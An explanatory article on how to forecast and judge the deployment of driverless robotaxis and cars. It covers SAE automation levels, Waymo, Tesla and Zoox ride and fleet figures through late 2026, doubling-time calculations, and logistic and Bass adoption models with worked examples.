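# Forecasting how fast driverless cars will be deployed, and judging whether the forecasts were right

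## What counts as deployment, and where it stands in late 2026

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on public roads, with nobody inside who could take over. Several companies now sell rides in such cars, mostly as robotaxis, which passengers book through an app. A deployment forecast is an estimate of how widely this service will be available by a given date, including the number of rides, the number of cars and the cities served. Carmakers, engineers, banks and amateur forecasters have published such forecasts for more than a decade, and most of the dates they gave have passed without the predicted deployment. Judging these forecasts requires agreed terms, a decision about what to count, and knowledge of where the industry stands today.

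### Level 4 and Level 5

The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person is driving and must watch the road throughout, even if the car handles both steering and speed. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, the car must bring itself to a safe stop without anyone taking over, for example if a sensor fails or a road floods.

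A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, hours and weather for which a company designed it. A shuttle circling a campus at walking pace is Level 4, and so is a taxi service across most of Phoenix. Level 5 has no such limits, and no company runs a Level 5 service. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* uses older SAE wording, in which a Level 5 car can handle every road and all weather that a human driver could manage.

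Adding a city to a Level 4 service widens its domain but doesn't make it Level 5, even though the numbering makes Level 5 look like the next step. A company could carry most of a country's taxi passengers without reaching Level 5, and a forecast that cars will drive themselves anywhere by 2030 could prove wrong even if driverless taxis are common by then. Level 4 suits fleets far better than private owners, because a taxi operator can refuse trips that leave the mapped area, keep its cars indoors during an ice storm, and send a van when one breaks down, while a family that buys a car expects it to work beyond that area and in winter weather.

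Levels also describe features rather than whole vehicles because, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* notes, a feature may be switched off or unavailable. For example, a customer's Tesla Model Y needs a driver who watches the road, while some Model Ys in Tesla's own taxi fleet carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

### Monitors and remote staff

Companies often start service in a new city with a safety monitor in the car. This employee, who may sit in any seat, watches the road and can stop or take over the vehicle. The service is not driverless while a monitor is aboard.

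Cars without a monitor on board still rely on people at a distance. In remote assistance, a person advises the car when it cannot interpret something, such as a hand-drawn detour sign, but the car still steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a network link. Remote driving requires a good connection at every moment, and it saves little labour because each moving car needs its own driver. With remote assistance, one person can look after many cars if the cars seldom need help.

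California's regulator collects figures on how often driverless cars need remote assistance. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026 for Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American service. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one roughly every 200 miles. Press reports often confuse remote assistance with remote driving. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, writes that staff steer Waymo's cars remotely when the cars cause a traffic jam, which would be remote driving.

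### The quantities a forecast can be about

Weekly paid rides are the closest measure of what the public gets from the technology. Driverless miles measure how much the cars drive, including trips to the charger and driving between customers. The two measures moved in opposite directions in California in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides there, 3% fewer than in the second quarter, while its miles rose 18% to 33.3 million. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, or that a pause in freeway driving may have left them badly spread out, but says the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Whether a June forecast of summer growth in Waymo's California service was correct therefore depends on whether growth is measured in miles or rides.

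Vehicles are easier to count, at least where a state keeps a register. On 17 November 2026, the Texas register listed 1,507 driverless vehicles from Tesla and 1,321 from Waymo, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla had taken the lead by adding 201 cars in one day. A registered car may not yet be carrying passengers, according to the article.

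Sources disagree even on how many cities Waymo serves. On 1 September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, put the new total at 13 metropolitan areas. The next day Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put it at 14 cities. Herger's post also lists 14 places, then says the number is really 15 because the list includes San José under San Francisco. A forecast of "14 cities by the end of September" could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which source, or which part of Herger's post, the judge used.

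Longer-range forecasts tend to be stated as a share of ride-hailing trips, new car sales or all miles driven, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same service. Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, a pace of about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's cars account for about one mile in 16,000. Americans also buy around 16 million new cars a year, and even if Waymo had bought its entire fleet in one year, it would have made one in 4,000 of those purchases. Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips is much larger, especially in San Francisco, where it has more than a thousand cars. A forecast that "driverless cars will take a fifth of the market by 2032" therefore needs to say which market it means,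 because it could describe a modest advance in one city or a transformation of the country.

### Where the operators stand

Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week at the start of September 2026, according to CNBC figures cited in MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026). Stumpf gives similar numbers for late October. Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet sizes, and outside estimates that try to make up for this can be far off. Herger scales up from a reported 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area to around 4 million a month for all cities, which would be over 900,000 a week. The weak step is assuming that a car in Tampa is as busy as one in San Francisco. Hubbard's state data show about 357,000 rides a week for all of California in September. If the national figure was a little over 500,000, California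 would have had up to 70% of the rides with perhaps 55% of the cars.

Amazon's Zoox uses a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. Federal safety rules are written for cars with steering wheels, so Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that it got one in July 2026, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year. In September it was charging for rides in Las Vegas and offering them free in San Francisco. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that service began there in late November with only employees as passengers. Zoox therefore serves one city if only paid service counts, two if free public service also counts, and three if employee-only service counts too.

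Tesla is the hardest to classify because it moved gradually from monitored to driverless service. It launched in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors and began offering the public rides without them in January 2026. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) found that only about 20 of its cars were running unsupervised by June 2026, although Tesla had announced driverless coverage of the entire Austin area. Tesla had also withdrawn 158 monitored cars from the San Francisco Bay Area. A count of all Tesla robotaxis would have fallen during the months when its driverless service began.

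Growth since then has been fast. In July Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles on its earnings call, according to Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). It drove 558,000 miles in the week to 18 October alone. By early December the fleet was averaging about 230,400 miles a day and had passed 10 million miles in total, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If all those daily miles are driverless, Tesla now drives about two fifths as far each day as Waymo did in the spring. But Tesla did not say whether the 10 million includes supervised driving, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

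The choice of measure decides which of the two companies is ahead, as these figures from Lambert, Herger and IT之家 show.

| Measure | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles a week, United States | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (week to 18 October 2026) |
| Driverless miles a week, Austin | about 406,000 (average, April to June 2026) | 438,000 (week to 18 October 2026) |
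| Driverless vehicles on the Texas register | 1,321 (17 November 2026) | 1,507 (17 November 2026) |
| Service area in Austin, square miles | 150 (September 2026) | 689 (December 2026) |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took the Austin mileage as proof that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert objects that Musk compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average, since Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Service area is an even weaker measure, because enthusiasts have found parts of Tesla's Austin zone where they could not order a car.

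The other large services are in China, but the figures for them here are about a year old, so they can't be ranked against the American ones above. Baidu, whose robotaxi arm is Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Pony.ai had just under 1,000 robotaxis that November. WeRide also operates in Abu Dhabi. Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, told 刘 that a denser fleet shortens waiting times and cuts empty driving. If Wang is right, rides can grow faster than vehicles once a city has enough cars, whereas in California last summer vehicles grew faster than rides.

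Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora, an American developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but said the observer would not drive. By October 2025 it had covered about 100,000 driverless miles, less than Waymo's cars now cover in a day.

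American news about privately owned driverless cars still consists mainly of promises. In October 2026 Tesla said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). It also said it might deliver its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to private buyers before the end of 2026. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that the buyers would not be able to use it. A forecast that the public could buy a car without a steering wheel in 2026 might therefore come true even if no owner could use one.

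### How to read a forecast

Many published forecasts are a single number. Goldman Sachs Research projects an American robotaxi market of $19 billion in 2030, and MATR gives the figure without a range, so readers can't tell how confident the bank is. A probability forecast states that confidence, for example as a 30% chance that Waymo will give a million paid rides in some week before 2028. If the event happens, that doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. It takes many forecasts to check whether they do.

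Forecasters usually give a median and an interval for a quantity. Suppose someone forecasts weekly driverless rides in the United States in 2031 with a median of 5 million and an 80% interval from 1.5 million to 15 million. They think the total is equally likely to be above or below 5 million, with a one-in-ten chance that it falls below 1.5 million and a one-in-ten chance that it exceeds 15 million. The interval extends further above the median than below it because growth compounds, so each end is about a factor of three from the median.

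Forecasts of dates need more care, because the event may never happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that driverless cars will drive a tenth of all American miles by 2035, a 45% chance by 2040 and a 55% chance by 2050. The median date is in the 2040s. A headline such as "driverless cars in the 2040s, expert predicts" would leave out both the 30% chance that it happens by 2035 and the 45% chance that it happens after 2050 or never. A forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median date.

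Without resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, people may later disagree about what happened. The forecast "Waymo will serve 14 cities by 30 September 2026" would need rules on whether San José counts separately from San Francisco, whether a city counts while its waiting list is still long, and whose list of cities to use.

### Why five to ten years is an awkward range

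Small differences in assumed growth produce large differences in ridership over a decade. Starting from 500,000 rides a week, growth of 30% a year gives 650,000 after one year, 1.9 million after five and 7 million after ten. If rides double every year, the figures are 1 million, 16 million and 512 million. The last figure is about 1.5 rides a week for every person in the United States.

Company plans do little to narrow the gap because they end too soon. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo aims to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Whether or not Waymo succeeds, a five-year forecast made in late 2026 would still have nearly four years to run.

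Present conditions constrain a forecast for 2031 more than one for 2060. Most of the cars that people bought in 2026 will still be on the road in 2031. Tesla's planned Cybercab plant near Berlin is due to start production in 2029, with an eventual capacity of up to a million cars a year, so a decision made in November 2026 will affect how many vehicles exist in the early 2030s. Rules written for today's small fleets can limit deployment just as much. If limited to 2,500 cars a year, Zoox could add at most 12,500 in five years, regardless of demand.

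## Extending the growth of driverless fleets

The simplest deployment forecast assumes that recent growth will continue. The forecaster chooses a series, such as weekly rides, estimates how long it takes to double, carries the doubling forward to the date in question, and then looks for anything that could break the trend. Any two figures in the series give a doubling time (ln is the natural logarithm):

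doubling time = time between the figures × ln 2 ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

Alphabet reported 250,000 paid Waymo rides a week in April 2025, and Waymo announced 500,000 in late March 2026, so weekly rides doubled in eleven months. If they doubled again in the same time, Waymo would reach 1 million rides a week in late February 2027.

### Waymo's rides by date

Waymo doesn't publish a regular national count of its rides, so outsiders compile one from announcements. *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026) gives 50,000 weekly rides for May 2024 and traces the 500,000 figure to a post by Waymo on X. The April 2025 figure comes from *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership*, and the February 2026 figure comes from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). In the latest statement, on 17 November 2026, a spokesperson cited "over half a million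 trips each week", according to FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*, which forecasts the number in Alphabet's next results.

| Period | Weekly paid rides | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 50,000 to 250,000 | about 5 months |
| April 2025 to early February 2026 | 250,000 to "more than 400,000" | at most 14 months |
| Early February to late March 2026 | "more than 400,000" to 500,000 | at least 5 months |
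| Late March to 17 November 2026 | 500,000 to "over half a million" | unknown |

Growth probably didn't speed up sharply in February and March 2026, although it appears to in the figures. February's figure of "more than 400,000" is a minimum, and Sacra, an investor research site, puts the weekly total at about 450,000 by December 2025. Using Sacra's figure instead, the doubling time is about nine months up to December and nearly two years from December to late March. Replacing one rough number with another turns an acceleration into a slowdown, so it is safer to measure growth over a year than over a few weeks.

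Monthly counts can also distort growth rates because months differ in length. In California, rides rose only 3% between December 2024 and February 2025, then 27% in March alone. But February has 28 days, while December and March have 31. Rides per day rose 14% over the two months to February and another 14% in March, so growth sped up much less than it appears to in the monthly counts.

A forecast also depends on which series is extended. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows that the miles passengers travel grew about tenfold between mid-2024 and September 2025, while rides grew about fivefold. Cumulative miles are a poor choice. Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) reports that Waymo's total rose from 171 million miles at the end of 2025 to more than 300 million in late October 2026, but it would have risen even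 if the fleet had stopped growing. Paid rides can undercount the service. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Waymo still could not charge Californians for trips in the Ojai, its newest vehicle.

### Whether growth slowed in 2026

Growth clearly slowed in California, where operators report every ride to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* finds that Waymo's rides in the state grew 26-fold in the two years to September 2025, and about threefold in the second of those years, which implies roughly ninefold growth in the first. Hubbard reports that rides grew 50% in the year to September 2026. The doubling time therefore rose from under four months to nearly eight, and then to about twenty. Hubbard considers September a fairer month for comparison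 than July or August because protests in Los Angeles had held down ridership in the summer of 2025.

Waymo's national growth is less certain. California had about 330,000 of its 500,000 weekly rides in the spring, leaving 170,000 elsewhere. If new cities had doubled the rides outside California by September, the national total would have been close to 700,000 and still on course to double in about a year. But Waymo would then have passed 600,000 without announcing it. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), mentioned Waymo's new vehicle in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* but gave no weekly ride figure, and FutureSearch found none in the October results either.

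The fleet's growth has slowed too. Waymo had 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*, and more than 3,000 that December. In November 2026 it recalled its entire fleet, which was 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The fleet doubled in about seven months during 2025, but has since grown at a rate that would double it in about 19 months.

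Miles are the exception. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million by 24 November, a doubling time of about ten months. Much of the extra driving may have been empty, as it was in California last summer, when miles driven with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo gives between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. Measured from late March, that range implies a doubling time of 16 months to nearly five years, so a national slowdown is likely, but its size is unknown.

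### Mayland's calculation

In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster with a record of accurate predictions, explains how he extended the trend before most of these figures existed. FRI had asked a panel what percentage of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. It supplied its own estimate of 0.27% for the fourth quarter of 2024 as a base rate.

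Before calculating anything, Mayland checked what counts as ride-hailing, whether SAE might redefine Level 4 before 2030, and whether FRI would calculate the outcome in the same way as the base rate. The base rate covered only Waymo, which publishes a fair amount of data, but a 2030 figure would also depend on what companies such as Tesla, Uber and Lyft chose to disclose.

He then settled on growth. From an analysis by Goldman Sachs and Waymo's own figures, he concluded that the share was doubling every year. Three doublings take the share from late 2024 to late 2027, and six take it to late 2030:

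- 2027: 0.27% × 2³ = 0.27% × 8 = 2.2%
- 2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ = 0.27% × 64 = 17.3%

These were his median forecasts. The base rate is for one quarter, but the question is about whole years. With steady doubling, a year's average is about a fifth lower than its fourth-quarter figure, so the same trend gives 13.6% for 2030 as a whole.

Mayland tested his forecast with a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. The forecast might be too low if regulators were lenient and Musk managed to turn a large number of existing Teslas into Level 4 taxis at once. It might be too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. He said a single year without growth would change his forecast dramatically.

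The arithmetic supports his claim. With one flat year there are five doublings instead of six, so the 2030 share is 0.27% × 32 = 8.6%, half the original figure, whether the flat year comes in 2026 or 2029. The industry would reach 17.3% only one year later than planned, but a forecast for a fixed date would be too high by a factor of two.

A modest change in the growth rate alters the forecast more. At 50% growth a year, a share of 0.27% becomes 3.1% by late 2030. If the share triples every year (200% growth), it reaches 197%, which is impossible. The median forecast from the experts on FRI's panel was 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year for three years from 0.27%. Mayland thought the experts had underestimated how long it would take companies to move from city to city and from one set of regulations to the next.

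### The share in late 2026

Two of Mayland's six years have now passed, and his trend implies a share of 1.08% for the fourth quarter of 2026. The actual share can be estimated by scaling up the base rate, which requires Waymo's weekly rides in late 2024. California recorded 1.50 million rides in that quarter, or 114,000 a week. Sacra puts the national total at about 200,000 a week in early 2025. A figure of 160,000, near the middle, seems reasonable. If Waymo now gives 600,000 rides a week and the ride-hailing market has stayed the same size, the share is:

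0.27% × 600,000 ÷ 160,000 = 1.0%

Changing any of these assumptions could change the share. If the whole market had grown 10% a year, the share would be 0.84%. If Waymo had also given only 500,000 rides, it would be 0.70%. Counting Tesla's rides could raise the share, but Tesla reports only miles, about 230,400 a day in early December. Waymo's cars in California drove about 8.2 miles for each ride in the third quarter, including empty driving. If all of Tesla's miles are driverless and its cars drive the same distance per ride, Tesla gives nearly 200,000 rides a week, and the share would rise to about 1.35%.

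The current level is therefore roughly where Mayland's trend put it, although recent growth has been slower than the trend. Rides more than doubled in 2025, which offset some or all of the slower growth since. If the share is now 1.0% and grows 50% a year, as California's rides did in the past year, it will reach 1.5% in late 2027 and 5% in late 2030. If it went back to doubling every year, it would reach 2% and 16% on those dates.

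### Two curves with different ceilings

Constant doubling must fail eventually. Mayland's own trend passes 100% in 2033. He expected the share to follow an adoption curve, with slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off, and he placed late 2024 near the beginning of the steep part. The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic:

share after t years = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ s − 1) × e^(−rt))

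Here s is the starting share, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while the share is still far below the ceiling. Suppose two curves start at 0.27% with r = ln 2, so they double every year at first. One has a ceiling of 100%, for a future in which driverless cars eventually take every ride-hailing trip. The other has a ceiling of 5%, for one in which they succeed only in parts of a few cities.

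| Date | Steady doubling | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Late 2026 | 1.08% | 1.07% | 0.93% |
| Late 2028 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Late 2030 | 17.3% | 14.8% | 3.9% |
| Late 2034 | 276% | 73% | 4.9% |

After two years the curves are 0.14 percentage points apart. The estimate of the current share ranges from 0.70% to 1.35%, so it is consistent with both curves. The difference won't be obvious until around 2028, when a forecast for 2030 will be much less useful.

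The ceiling can instead be calculated from the slowdown in growth, but the result is unreliable this early in the curve. If the national share is 1.0% and is growing 50% a year, the logistic formula with the same r puts the ceiling at about 2.4%. In that formula, growth slows only because the share is nearing the ceiling, so a pause in freeway driving or a late delivery of cars would lower the estimate. A year earlier, when California's rides were tripling, the same calculation would have had no solution. Adoption models that estimate the growth rate and the ceiling together from data have the same difficulty at this stage. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from elsewhere, such as the cost of a ride or the number of cities where a service could cover its costs.

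### Waymo's targets for 2026 and 2027

Waymo's target required faster growth than Mayland assumed. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (December 2025) states that the company began giving more than 1 million rides a month in the spring and was "on a path" to give that many a week by the end of 2026. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* attributes the same expectation to Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive. The wording was firmer by February 2026. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Mawakana forecasts that Waymo will exceed 1 million paid weekly rides in the United States by the end of the year, whereas the December statement did not limit the target to paid or American rides.

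By mid-November Waymo was claiming a little over half of that. It would have to add several hundred thousand weekly rides in six weeks to reach the target, so it will almost certainly miss. FutureSearch forecasts a median of 650,000 for the next figure Alphabet reports, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000. But Alphabet could repeat "over half a million" whatever the true number is, so the reported figure may not show how many rides Waymo is providing.

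The evidence for Waymo's fleet plans is weaker. Stumpf attributes the plans, 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, to a report by the news site Semafor, which cited people familiar with them. The 4,488 vehicles in November's recall are 56% of the 2026 figure and 22% of the 2027 figure. Waymo added about 620 vehicles between June and November, about 120 a month. It would need about 3,500 more by the end of December to reach 8,000. To reach 20,000 a year later, it would need to add nearly 1,200 a month from now on, about ten times the recent rate.

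The ride target is consistent with the fleet plan, since a million rides a week spread over 8,000 cars is 125 per car. Waymo averaged about 167 per car in spring 2025, when its fleet was much smaller, and now averages between 111 and 156, depending on how many rides "over half a million" means. Without the extra cars, the target was out of reach even if there was enough demand, because each of the 4,488 cars would have had to give 223 rides a week, or 32 a day.

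Waymo has met at least one fleet target. In May 2025 it planned to add 2,000 vehicles to its 1,500 by 2026, for a total of 3,500, and it had 3,871 by June 2026. That was on time if "by 2026" meant the end of the year. If the deadline was the beginning of the year, it is unclear whether Waymo met it, because the only public figure for December 2025 is "more than 3,000".

### Cars, depots, staff and money

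For rides to keep growing, everything they require must grow too, including the number of vehicles. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from November 2026, it would reach about 72,000 vehicles in late 2030, and Waymo would have to add 36,000 of them in the final year.

In theory, the suppliers could deliver that many. Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers and fits its sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes the plant as a 239,000-square-foot building, run with the parts maker Magna, that will initially equip thousands of Jaguars. Waymo expects it to produce "tens of thousands" of robotaxis a year at full capacity, according to *Waymo says it will add 2,000 more robotaxis in 2026*, and a finished car can pick up its first passenger within 30 minutes of leaving. Hyundai has said that it will build tens of thousands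 of Ioniq 5s for Waymo. The more immediate problem is increasing production. Doubling the fleet even once over the next year would take about 370 new cars a month, three times the recent rate, not counting replacements for old ones.

Each city also needs depots where staff charge, clean and repair the cars. Mawakana told Bloomberg that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides in a few months, but that other cities take much longer, especially those without rules for robotaxis. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by the end of October. Waymo had talked about preparing for service in more than 20 additional cities during the year.

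Driverless fleets still need remote staff, and that need is hard to reduce. Hubbard finds that the rate of remote assistance in California was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, about one stop every 200 miles, so the work grew as fast as the miles did. In the third quarter there were about 1,760 stops a day. If mileage doubled every year for four more years, California would have about 28,000 stops a day, unless the cars came to need less help.

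Capital is the last constraint. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. If the whole loss were Waymo's and it stayed constant, that $21 billion would cover about ten quarters. At an assumed $100,000 each, the 15,500 more vehicles Waymo needs to reach a fleet of 20,000 would cost $1.55 billion, less than the division lost that quarter. A forecaster who extends yearly doubling to 2030 is therefore also assuming that Waymo's losses will shrink as it grows, or that investors will put in more money before the decade ends.

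## Modelling adoption and the replacement of the car fleet

When growth has not gone on long enough to show where it will stop, forecasters often borrow a curve from research on how people take up new products. A widely used one comes from Frank Bass, a marketing researcher who published it in 1969. Bass distinguished innovators, who buy without regard to what others have done, from imitators, who are more likely to buy as owners become more common. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already adopted the product, then:

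growth in F per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

The term 1 − F is the share still to adopt. Each year a fraction p of these people adopt independently of others, and a further fraction qF adopt because others already have. At first F is close to zero, so nearly all the growth comes from p. Imitation then takes over, and growth finally slows because few potential buyers are left. With p set to zero the equation becomes the logistic curve used above for ride-hailing, which needs some owners to start with, because otherwise there is nobody to imitate. The solution is:

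F after t years = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Suppose one potential buyer in a thousand adopts independently each year, so p = 0.001. The first two columns of results use this value with different strengths of imitation. The last column doubles p to 0.002.

| Years after launch | p = 0.001, q = 0.4 | p = 0.001, q = 0.5 | p = 0.002, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
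| 10 | 12% | 23% | 21% |
| 15 | 50% | 79% | 67% |

Raising q from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.6 percentage points to the five-year forecast and nearly doubles the ten-year forecast. The five-year difference is about the size of the uncertainty in today's driverless share of American ride-hailing. Doubling p has almost the same effect as raising q, and it would be hard to tell from a survey whether one or two people in a thousand would buy a driverless car unprompted.

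With enough data, a forecaster can estimate both numbers. *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion* (El Zarwi, Vij and Walker, 2017) uses two and a half years of membership records from a carsharing service in an American city. It relates the number of new members in each period to the number who had already joined and to the square of that number, and estimates p = 0.0051, q = 0.2108 and a ceiling of 2,200 members. If those are monthly rates, as the records suggest, sign-ups peaked in month 17 and membership had reached 94% of the ceiling by month 30, when the records end. The ceiling was easy to estimate because most of the growth had already happened, which also left little to forecast.

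Although this curve was well supported, the company could not use it to choose between expansion plans. El Zarwi and colleagues compared three plans, including a new station outside a technology firm, and the Bass forecast was the same for all of them because nothing in the equation represents stations. A Bass curve for robotaxis would likewise not change if Waymo opened in ten more cities. The researchers also built a more detailed model that included locations. It forecast months 27 to 29 well but was wrong for month 30, when sign-ups fell sharply even though a new station had just opened. The researchers suggest that a competitor or a problem with the service may have caused the fall.

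### The European scenarios

Forecasters of driverless car sales have no such records. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses the Bass model to project sales of new passenger cars at each SAE level in the European Union and Britain up to 2050. The team, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collected estimates from 28 academic papers, reports and media articles, drew a baseline curve, and showed it to seven experts in interviews of 25 to 40 minutes. They then revised the baseline and added a slow and a fast scenario.

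In the slow scenario, companies invest little, national laws conflict and the public distrusts the cars. In the baseline, investment grows steadily, the law keeps pace, and good experience with Level 3 builds trust in Levels 4 and 5. The fast scenario adds subsidies and favourable laws. The first difference between the scenarios is the year when each level reaches 1% of new registrations.

| | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
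|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 reaches 1% | 2030 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| Level 4 reaches 1% | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Level 5 reaches 1% | after 2050 | 2045 | 2035 |
| Imitation (q) for Level 4 | 0.26 | 0.335 | printed as 0.04, probably 0.4 |

The value printed for the fast scenario would make it slower than the slow one, so it is almost certainly a misprint. In every scenario p is 0.002, which the team took from studies of earlier car technologies in Europe. Applying the equation year by year gives about 46 million Level 4 cars sold by the end of 2050 in the baseline and about 12 million in the slow scenario. Much of that gap arises because sales start five years later in the slow scenario.

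Duboz and colleagues say they chose q to make the curves pass through particular values, because they had too little adoption data to estimate it. For Level 2, the target was 39% of new cars in 2025, a projection by the consultancy Roland Berger. For Level 3, it was 8% in 2030, from two other forecasts. Level 4 had only an assumed starting point of 1% in 2035, and its baseline q is the same as Level 3's. The projected spread of Level 4 cars therefore seems to rest on other people's forecasts for Level 3 cars, which still need a driver ready to take over.

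Five of the seven experts interviewed thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, and one suggested that it could start in 2045. The team moved the baseline date only from 2040 to 2045, the most optimistic date it reports from the interviews. One expert called the 39% target for Level 2 too ambitious and proposed 25% to 30%, but the team kept 39% in the final curve.

A model built this way can work out what a set of assumptions implies. If Level 4 reaches 1% of sales in 2035 and then spreads at the assumed rate, the equation shows how many cars manufacturers would have to equip, and the team used such figures to estimate the economic value of the extra hardware and software. The total was €1.5 trillion by 2050 in the baseline, between about €950 billion in the slow scenario and €2.6 trillion in the fast one. (The yearly figures in the text, which rise from €10 billion to €18 billion,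 would add up to less than €600 billion, so there is an error in one or the other.)

The model assumes the 2035 date, so it cannot provide evidence that the date is right. Nobody has said how likely the outcome is to fall between the slow and fast scenarios, so they do not form an 80% interval. The model would also be hard to prove wrong, because if Level 4 sales were twice the baseline in 2040, the team could raise q to make the curve fit again. Duboz and colleagues list further limits: the model keeps p and q constant over time, uses one set of values for all the countries, and leaves out subsidies, competition and changes in regulation.

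### Asking people in Nashville

Surveys can also be used to estimate how readily people would buy driverless cars. For *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021), Dubey, Sharma and colleagues surveyed 1,495 residents of Nashville, Tennessee, in the second half of 2020. Each respondent made three choices between a conventional car and a privately owned Level 5 car that cost 20% to 50% more. The questions also differed in how many of the respondent's friends and neighbours already had a Level 5 car. In a separate exercise, people received information about driverless cars, such as crash rates, and said what they would tell their friends.

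The researchers used the answers to estimate how price, word of mouth and risk aversion affected the choice. They then created a simulated population of 421,223 households, matched to census data, and connected each household to others like it. The simulation ran one year at a time from 2021 to 2050. Each year the price fell, word spread between households, and some that didn't have a driverless car bought one.

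The main forecast assumed that driverless cars would start at $40,000, that their price would fall 5% a year and that 90% of buyers would be satisfied. Under these assumptions, they reached half the market in 15.5 years and about 85% in 30. If only 30% of buyers were satisfied, reaching half took 17 years. Varying the speed of progress on crashes and legal liability changed the main forecast's 15.5 years to between 14.5 and 16. Price mattered far more, since with cuts of 1% a year instead of 5%, the share in 2050 was only 15% to 20%.

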